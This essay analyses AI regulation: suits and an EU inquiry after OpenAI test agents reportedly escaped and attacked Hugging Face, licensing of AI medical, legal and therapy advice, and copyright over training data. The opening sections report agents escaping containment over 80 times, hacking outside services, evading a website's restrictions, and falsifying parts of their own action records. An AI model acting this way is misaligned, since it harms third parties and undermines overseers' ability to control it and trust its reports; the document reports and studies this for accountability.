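On 29 September, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI, including any agents it builds, from entering computer systems without permission. It is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

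LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, and it is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge business practices that break other laws. It also cites AB 316, a California law that stops companies from using the defence that their AI caused the harm on its own. AB 316 is an example of a small amendment that makes old rules easier to apply to agents. But it only removes a defence, and the anti-hacking law applies to people who act "knowingly", so LASST may still have to show that someone at OpenAI had that knowledge.

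LASST's second difficulty is that the agents did not attack it. Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property themselves. LASST says it meets this requirement because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack.

Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. Unless Hugging Face brings its own claim, OpenAI will not have to compensate it, however strong that claim might be. This is the third factor in Shavell's test, whether the victim would actually sue the company that caused the harm.

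### Europe's inquiry

The European Union already had a law written for AI, so its response tests a new governance tool as well as existing institutions. Under the AI Act, companies that build the most capable models have to identify and limit the dangers those models create. But the European Commission's AI Office could not start enforcing those rules until 2 August, three weeks after the attack. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

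OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during tests, both voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the office had found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control.

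The Commission's main problem is that the AI Act exempts research. Lawyers told journalists that the exemption covers model testing, and both companies' attacks happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

The Commission could argue that the exemption covers experiments but not resulting attacks on outsiders. People familiar with its thinking suggested a similar argument, that the attacks could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In early December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations that might open that month or in January, but officially it had only asked for information and was still assessing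 the replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, which would be $900 million for a company with sales of $30 billion.

The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, but it is uncertain how this applies to attacks by agents. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. For example, the Act would be harder to apply to an attack carried out entirely by an unreleased model.

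The Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a developer must report it, so much depends on the company's own judgment. In another incident in May, thousands of OpenAI's agents reportedly got around restrictions on a German website for software developers and posted about 18,000 messages there. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about this, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But it sent no formal report about an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software code, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

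### California's suit

American states first turned to their consumer-protection laws. Alabama's attorney general soon demanded documents from OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken such a law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in what was apparently the first suit by a state over the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarises reports by the BBC and the *Guardian*.

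Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and that it broke its own safety policies while assuring the public that it had strict controls. The suit's two claims are public nuisance and unfair competition. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

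California's Civil Code has since 1872 defined a public nuisance as an activity that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a community or a considerable number of people. Typical examples are a factory that pollutes a neighbourhood or an obstruction on a public road. The state has to prove that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant helped to create it. It does not have to prove that OpenAI sold anything or wanted to hurt anyone.

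Whether OpenAI knew of the danger may still matter. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint in houses, a California appeals court held paint companies responsible partly because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta's allegations about the earlier warnings would help him meet a similar requirement here.

It will be harder to show that the nuisance affects the public, because the July attack was mainly on one company. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that these people should not have to pay to protect themselves from its experiments. Courts have sometimes treated explosives stored near houses as a nuisance before anything explodes, which supports his argument. But the danger from stored explosives is easier to measure than the danger from the next test of a model. In June, the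 Florida Attorney General also accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, but that suit is about products OpenAI has released to the public.

California's second claim, unfair competition, covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove the fraudulent kind, Bonta must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. Unlike LASST, he does not have to show that anyone lost money. This is probably the easier claim to prove because he can compare the company's promises with its conduct, as in the other states' deception suits, but OpenAI could avoid it in future by promising less. The "unfair" kind is more useful for prevention because it can cover dangerous testing whatever the company has promised, though California courts have not settled on one test of unfairness.

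Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous (complaint; Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The ordinary maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, which would hardly affect its decisions. If the court counted a misleading promise to each of a million customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Profits may be hard to calculate for a research model that OpenAI does not sell. An order to change how the company tests its models could therefore matter more than the money.

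OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

### Law, information or timing?

Product liability law is of little help to Hugging Face because OpenAI had not released the research model that did much of the damage. The European Union's new product rules would not have helped either, since they apply to products on the market and do not cover damage to property used only for work. A negligence claim does not require a sale, but American courts are often reluctant to award damages in these cases when the only loss is financial.

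Existing law has gaps, but they are narrower than they first appear. Federal hacking law requires knowledge that OpenAI's staff may not have had, and the AI Act may not cover tests. But if the court accepts Bonta's arguments, nuisance and unfair competition law can both apply to what a company does before it releases a product.

Lack of information is a more serious problem. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that it refused to describe all of these incidents in detail, and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The number is hard to interpret without that detail, because it could include brief escapes that harmed nobody as well as attacks on other companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes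 the July attack as the most severe incident of this kind that the company has found.

METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it. Two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that some decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by its concern not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records METR checked, so investigators cannot rely on such records without checking them. METR now wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder.

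Under existing law, a court can order a company to hand over evidence it has kept secret, but only once a lawsuit begins. California did not sue until four months after the attack. OpenAI had seen agents escaping in late May, about six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Before July, there might have been no victim who could sue and no outsider who knew that anything was wrong. A duty to report escapes could have helped only if it covered unreleased models and escapes that had not yet hurt anyone, and if officials could have responded within those six weeks.

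Even so, there is a good case that California's suit shows old law working. Bonta did not need a new agency or a law about frontier models. He argues in his complaint that AI developers must act safely and lawfully "like any business". His office used its ordinary power to demand documents to learn about the 80 incidents. A court could order better containment before a more harmful attack occurs. California also went to court while the Commission, which has a law written for AI, was still assessing replies to its questions.

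This argument is persuasive about holding OpenAI to account, but less so about preventing attacks by other developers' agents. If Bonta wins, the order will bind only OpenAI. A ruling would warn Anthropic, which has had similar incidents, but California might have to sue it to get the same changes. The judge would also have to decide how securely a company must contain a model that can hack, and then check for years that OpenAI was complying, though courts can appoint experts to help. A regulator could instead set one standard for every developer and inspect their test environments before an attack, if the law covered unreleased models and the regulator had enough staff.

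## Should AI that gives medical, legal or psychological advice be licensed like a professional?

People who give medical, legal or psychological advice for a living usually need a licence, so the law regulates them before anyone is hurt. The parents in the epilepsy case want those laws to cover OpenAI too. According to Law360, they allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed their daughter's tapering schedule. Several American states now ban AI from working as a therapist, while Utah is letting it renew prescriptions. Some health researchers want to license the AI itself.

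### What a licence does

A medical licence shows that a doctor has passed exams and trained under supervision. It also limits what the doctor may do and imposes duties towards patients, such as keeping records and protecting confidentiality. A patient harmed by a doctor's carelessness can sue for malpractice, and the court compares the doctor's work with that of a competent colleague. Even if nobody sues, a licensing board can suspend the doctor or revoke their licence. Licences for lawyers and psychologists work in much the same way.

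Licensing exams are poorly suited to AI. Examiners can ask about only a small part of medicine, and they assume that someone who answers well can also question a patient and notice what is missing. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested this assumption for chatbots. The study gave 1,298 adults in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could consult one of three AI models, while a control group used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, which was no better than the control group. Users often left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions,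 but a written exam would not show whether they do.

Limits on scope suit a product that does one thing, such as renewing prescriptions, because the company can program it to refuse other requests. They are much harder to apply to a general chatbot, which may answer questions about rashes, tax returns and divorces.

A model cannot owe anyone a duty or pay damages, so people harmed by its advice can get compensation only if the law holds the company that runs it, or a professional supervising it, responsible.

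Licensing boards deter careless doctors by threatening their livelihoods, which would have no effect on a model. Suspending a model's licence would still stop the harm, and would stop every copy on the company's own servers at once. But it would also cut off every user, including those with no other source of advice, so a board might hesitate to do it. Because a company can replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor's skills change slowly, a licence would also have to cover a particular version or specify which changes require a new test.

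### State bans on AI therapy

Illinois enacted the best-known ban in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes if they take full responsibility for the results, but not to make treatment decisions, detect emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The state's licensing department can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

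The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not "purport to offer therapy". An app marketed as a therapist is clearly illegal. The act is less clear about a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that comforts a distressed user, because the act defines therapy by the purpose of the service and ChatGPT has no single purpose.

According to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*, the department relies on complaints from the public, and the company behind the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois until it knew what the law required. News outlets do not seem to have reported any fines yet. If other companies do the same as Ash's, the ban could leave people with general chatbots instead of products built for mental health.

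Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, lists six states with laws aimed at such chatbots, omitting Colorado and Maine but adding Utah. The totals differ partly because "ban" is a loose description. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), Tennessee's law stops companies from presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. A company could therefore comply by changing its marketing. Rhode Island's law is closer to Illinois's but does not take effect until January 2027.

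Vermont's law is better designed than Illinois's. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) also reserves mental health services for professionals, but it exempts studies approved by an ethics board and lets professionals prescribe software authorised by the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This gives developers a way to show that a product works and then sell it, which the Illinois act does not. Vermont also lets private individuals sue under its consumer-protection law, so enforcement does not depend entirely on officials.

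### Chatbots that pose as doctors

California chose a narrower rule. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends existing restrictions on professional titles to AI, so a company may not use words in a chatbot or its advertising that imply a licensed person is providing the care. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The boards that already license doctors and nurses enforce the law and can ask a court for an injunction. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists only small steps to implement it, an article in the board's newsletter and a new enforcement code.

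Pennsylvania is attempting something similar without a new law. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, asks a court to stop Character.AI from practising medicine without a licence. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, a court can stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured, so the state does not have to prove that the chatbot caused harm, which is so difficult for the families suing over chatbot deaths. Character.AI's bankruptcy may not end the case, since the halt it places on lawsuits generally does not apply to a state enforcing its public-safety laws.

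The state's evidence includes a false medical licence number that a Character.AI chatbot gave an investigator. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a similar test by a reporter at the news organisation Spotlight PA. The reporter picked ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, chose or created doctor characters, described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. When the reporter asked for a licence number, chatbots on five sites gave false Pennsylvania numbers.

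An official could repeat that test in an afternoon, so rules against impersonation are easy to enforce. But they don't protect a patient who gets a dangerous dosing schedule from a chatbot that displays a notice that it is not a doctor.

### When does advice become practice?

Some private claimants go further than Pennsylvania and argue that personal advice from a chatbot is itself unlicensed practice. Nippon Life, an insurer, is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice to Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim against the insurer. She uploaded her lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* recounts that ChatGPT replied that she was, and that she then dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case. According to the complaint, as reported in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she filed 21 motions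 with ChatGPT's help, then used it to bring a new lawsuit. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). This does not fully answer the claim, because Nippon is suing OpenAI rather than ChatGPT. The harder issue, which also arises under the European Union's product rules, is what counts as only providing information. ChatGPT applies the law to the user's own facts, which makes it more like a lawyer than a law book. But Nippon is an odd party to bring the claim, because licensing laws mainly protect clients and Nippon was the client's opponent.

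Similar claims have appeared in medical cases. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a suit that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

If a court accepted this argument in full, OpenAI could be breaking the law whenever ChatGPT gave personal medical or legal advice, even if the advice was right. OpenAI's safest response would be to make ChatGPT refuse such questions. To help injured users without making good advice illegal, a court could let them sue for negligence and treat the profession's standards as evidence of how careful the advice should have been.

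### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

Utah has done the opposite and suspended its licensing rules for selected companies. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, changes to treatment and controlled drugs. The company's doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes to a pharmacy. In later phases, they check decisions after prescriptions are sent, and eventually they check only a random sample.

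Utah's medical licensing board found out about the trial from the news, and eleven of its members wrote to the state asking it to stop the trial. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the five specialists overseeing the trial include no doctors. Utah has since set up a joint working group with the board, but it would have been better to consult the board before the trial began, because its members know how renewals go wrong.

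Doctronic says its results show 97 percent agreement with doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains how the company calculated a similar figure for the first five months. The first doctor agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the remaining cases, that doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. The 97 percent includes every case that either doctor approved. Both doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. When the AI refused a renewal and referred the patient to a doctor, the doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of cases.

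By the end of September, the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Nonalgorithmic reports, citing data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, that both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 of the renewals they checked. The company reports no adverse events. But when nothing goes wrong in *n* cases, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. For 600 renewals, that is one in 200. If Doctronic handled 100,000 renewals a year at that rate, 500 patients could be harmed annually. A clean record over the threshold of 250 requests would be weaker evidence, ruling out only rates above 1.2 percent.

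Some of the medicines, including the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests for safe use. According to researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, public documents do not show whether the system can see test results or doctors' notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the system's information with what doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair, since a busy doctor may not look at the full record either. But a worried doctor can order a blood test, and the software cannot detect a problem in data it never receives.

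Doctronic is held less responsible than a doctor would be. The same researchers found that its terms deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and send disputes to private arbitration. Utah also released the company from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and its agreement with Utah preserves patients' legal remedies, but the company's terms could make those remedies hard to use. Utah therefore waived some of a licence's other protections along with the requirement that the prescriber be human. It could restore those protections as conditions of the next agreement without passing a new law.

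In October, Utah announced more trials. One lets AI write first prescriptions for acne, but a doctor must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that another covers physical therapy after childbirth and that the state is bringing in outside evaluators. Those evaluators should make the results more credible than figures from a company's own doctors.

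### Licensing the AI itself

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, called Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in a 2026 article. He had already proposed an alternative with colleagues. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that the FDA's system for approving software as a medical device suits narrow tools better than models with many abilities. They suggest licensing clinical AI much as states license doctors. Penn LDI, the university's health-economics institute, sets out how the parts would correspond:

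| Part of the licence | Doctor | Clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | National board exams | Exams on defined skills |
| Supervised practice | Clinical training | Trial in approved health systems |
| Scope | Permitted services | Permitted tasks, patients and degree of autonomy |
| Renewal | Continuing education and periodic tests | Yearly retest and review of clinical results |
| Discipline | Fines, retraining, suspension | Probation, compulsory fixes, suspension |
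| Liability | Potentially clinicians, health systems and manufacturers | Supervising clinician and institution, or the developer where autonomy is high |

The supervised trial matters most, because it would test the AI with real patients who forget symptoms and misread answers. A yearly retest would be too infrequent for a model that changes several times a year, so a regulator would also need to hear about major updates before they reach patients.

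Shifting liability to the developer as the AI becomes more independent also makes sense. A doctor who reviews every prescription can catch the AI's mistakes, but without that review only the developer can prevent them. Under this rule, Doctronic could not disclaim responsibility once its doctors stopped checking each renewal.

The proposal would need both existing institutions and a new one. State medical boards could discipline the AI and the FDA could assess it before use, while a new federal board coordinated them. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, a sympathetic editorial in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, raises concerns about whether regulators have enough expertise and who would be responsible for a licensed system. In an account reposted by CHLPI, Harvard's health-law centre, developers would get a licence for the base model. Licensing the finished service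 would be better, because the same model could be safe with access to blood tests and dangerous without it.

Other proposals require less proof. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe without human sign-off if the FDA and the state concerned had authorised it. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), written for states to copy, would set rules on liability and insurance, but would require a supermajority of a board to restrict what the AI may do. This requirement is meant to stop doctors on the board from protecting their own business, but it would also make mistakes hard to correct. On a nine-member board with a two-thirds rule, four members could block a restriction even after patients had been hurt.

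### Licensing the engineers

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma would instead require the engineers who build commercial AI products to be licensed. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she argues that these engineers now answer to companies that put profit before safety. Under her proposal, engineers would set technical standards and discipline colleagues who break them. A licensed engineer could then refuse an unsafe order by citing a professional duty, as a civil engineer can refuse to approve a weak bridge.

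That protection would be valuable, but the comparison with bridges is weak because AI developers still lack dependable tests. Large teams build these models, so it would often be unclear whose licence was at stake. A narrower rule could require one named, qualified person to approve each release of a medical AI service. That person would risk their career if the company hid a known fault, a kind of pressure that does not work on a model.

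### Who would lose cheap help?

Licensing can protect professionals from competition as well as patients from harm. IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the state's licensing department, lists protecting mental health workers' jobs among the law's benefits. A health workers' union and the California Medical Association sponsored California's law on titles. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a 2026 bill, sponsored by a nurses' association, to stop AI from independently performing clinical work that requires a licence. These groups may be right about the dangers, but legislators should ask for evidence from other sources.

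For someone with no therapist, the alternative to a chatbot may be no treatment at all. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) made roughly that comparison, assigning 210 American adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about six points in the Therabot group and less than three in the waiting-list group. The trial was small and short, and staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong. It supports allowing tested and supervised products, which Vermont's law does more clearly than Illinois's, but it doesn't support the unsupervised use of any chatbot that sounds sympathetic.

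Evidence on legal advice is less encouraging. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 questions to legal research tools sold to lawyers, which gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. The tools were 2024 versions, so current ones may do better. A lawyer can check a doubtful citation before filing it, but a tenant facing eviction may not know to check it.

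Requiring a human professional could become harmful if AI gets good enough. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a *JAMA* article on the website of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, disputes the common view that AI without a doctor will be medicine's "economy class". If the article is right about some tasks, requiring a doctor's signature for them would raise the price of care without improving it. Lawmakers can allow for this by letting a service work with less supervision as its results with real patients improve. Utah's phases already do this in principle, but 250 cases are too few to justify removing the doctor.

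## Can existing law govern where training data and AI-made content come from?

Developers train models on books, web pages, photographs and, increasingly, text that other models wrote. Data provenance is the record of where such data came from, who made it and on what terms others may use it. The demand for better records comes from three worries: a developer may have taken the data unlawfully, lawfully obtained data may still make a model dangerous, and people may be unable to tell a model's articles and videos from human ones. Copyright law is old and well tested on unlawful copying, but it does almost nothing to address the other two worries.

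### What courts have decided about training

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was taken and the effect on the market for it.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup applied these factors in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by three authors. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books, but it had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. Alsup compared training to a reader learning from books to write something new, and held that it was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), the ruling meant in practice that companies could train on books they had bought legally but not on illegal copies.

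Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial over the library. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed works, before costs and fees are deducted, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). That is four times the usual minimum of $750. The maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion for the whole list, which helps explain why Anthropic settled. Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works by April 2026. Several appeals against the settlement are under way, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

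Buying a used copy of every listed book at $20 each would have cost less than $10 million. Piracy cost Anthropic about 150 times as much, which gives other developers a strong reason to buy their books. But authors earn nothing from second-hand sales, so the ruling does much more to protect them from piracy than to get them paid for training.

The settlement also left out many people, because it covers only books registered with the US Copyright Office by certain deadlines. Authors who had not registered can still sue, but American law generally denies them the fixed damages that make a suit worth bringing. The settlement does not cover claims about what Claude writes or about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Because it is a settlement, it also closes the case without setting a precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points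 out.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the authors who sued had produced too little evidence that Meta's models hurt sales of their books. He thought training would often be unlawful if copyright owners could show that AI-written books were flooding the market. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both decisions depended on the facts before each judge, and that the Copyright Office had already concluded in May 2025 that some training might be fair use and some might not.

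The first American appeal ruling on AI training, issued on 29 September 2026, went against the developer. The start-up Ross Intelligence had built a search engine for legal questions. Its contractors prepared about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. The lower court had found that Ross unlawfully copied 2,243 headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and upheld that result. Ross had used a competitor's material for a very similar purpose, and some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross.

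People disagree about what the ruling means for chatbots. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a post for a group that represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) thinks it threatens chatbot developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the "merger" rule, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Ross's software only found passages in judges' opinions and generated no text of its own. In *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, Jahner (2026) adds that it competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with most of the works it was trained on. The ruling is therefore most dangerous for a company that trains on a rival's product to replace it. It gives less guidance on a chatbot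 trained on novels, where Chhabria's question about market harm is still open. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Williams (2026) still described the law as unsettled in November 2026.

European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled largely against Getty Images, which had sued the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store Getty's photographs. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics, so the court concluded that the model contained copies. That evidence accounts for much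 of the difference between the two rulings.

EU law allows companies to copy works for "text and data mining" if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the rights. The Munich court held that this exception does not cover a model that memorises a work. Where the exception does apply, developers still have to find and respect owners' reservations, which must usually be machine-readable for online works.

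### Privacy law and orders to delete

Privacy law covers personal data whether or not anyone owns the copyright. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, until OpenAI explained how it used people's data and gave them a way to object. In May 2025, a court in Cologne let Meta train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could opt out. In both cases, privacy law changed the conditions for training but did not stop it.

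Regulators can go further and order a company to delete a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. A year later, it made the diet company WW delete algorithms built on data it had collected unlawfully from children. European privacy regulators agreed in December 2024 that they too could order a model deleted in some cases.

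Ordering a company to delete a model trained on unlawful data is a deterrent because the company cannot keep the benefit of the data by paying a fine. But this remedy best suits a small model built mostly from one unlawful source. Deleting a frontier model because a few thousand of its billions of documents were unlawful would also hurt everyone who relies on it, and no regulator seems to have ordered this. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

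### Owners cannot sue over use they cannot see

A photographer can find a stolen picture on a website but usually cannot find out whether a developer trained a model on it, because models rarely reproduce a particular work and developers keep their training data secret. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* first based their case on Books3, a collection of pirated books whose contents outsiders had examined. Anthropic's much larger downloads became known only during the lawsuit.

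Secrecy can make infringement profitable. Suppose a developer wants to use a million works that would each cost $100 to license, for a total of $100 million. If every owner who could prove the copying received $3,000, as in *Bartz*, but only one in a hundred could prove it, the developer would pay $30 million and save $70 million by not licensing. Licensing would be cheaper only if more than one owner in thirty could prove the copying.

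Developers may not know the terms of their own data either. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of AI data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70 percent of them, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. A 2024 follow-up covering 14,000 web domains found that owners were quickly closing their sites to AI crawlers. In one year, at least 28 percent of the most important and best-maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text, became fully restricted. These counts predate today's disclosure laws, but the licence errors show why a developer cannot assume that the licence on a download page is right.

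The EU's AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office could enforce this from 2 August 2026. In the official template, the company names large public datasets, states whether it licensed private data, and lists the web domains it took the most content from, which for most companies means the top 10 percent by volume. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

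California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data online. They must give the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material and whether they bought or licensed any of it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, arguing that it forced companies to reveal trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

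So far the disclosures have been of limited use to owners. The descriptions that OpenAI and Anthropic have published mostly list broad categories, such as public web pages, material from partners and data from users. A novelist can learn from them that the training data included copyrighted books, but not whether hers was one of them. The EU's list of domains lets a newspaper look for its own website, but it doesn't help an author whose book reached the developer through somebody else's site. The Swiss universities behind Apertus, an open model released in 2025, showed that fuller disclosure is possible by publishing enough for outsiders to reconstruct its training data. But they had chosen openly available data, and a company with billions of dollars at stake has more to hide from competitors and claimants.

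A better rule would let copyright owners ask whether particular works were used. In 2023, *The Atlantic* published a searchable index of Books3, and thousands of authors found their books in it. A court or copyright office could offer something similar if developers had to keep complete records and answer queries in confidence. An owner would learn only about her own work, so developers would keep most of their trade secrets. The TRAIN Act, a bill in Congress, takes this approach. An owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work could obtain a subpoena for the relevant records, and if the developer refused, a court could presume that it had copied the work. Searches would sometimes be difficult because quotations and pirated copies of a book are scattered across the web, but they would address owners' lack of evidence. Copyright law already provides the right to sue and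 the damages, so the best solution here is to keep existing law and add a stronger duty of disclosure.

### Lawful data can still be unsafe

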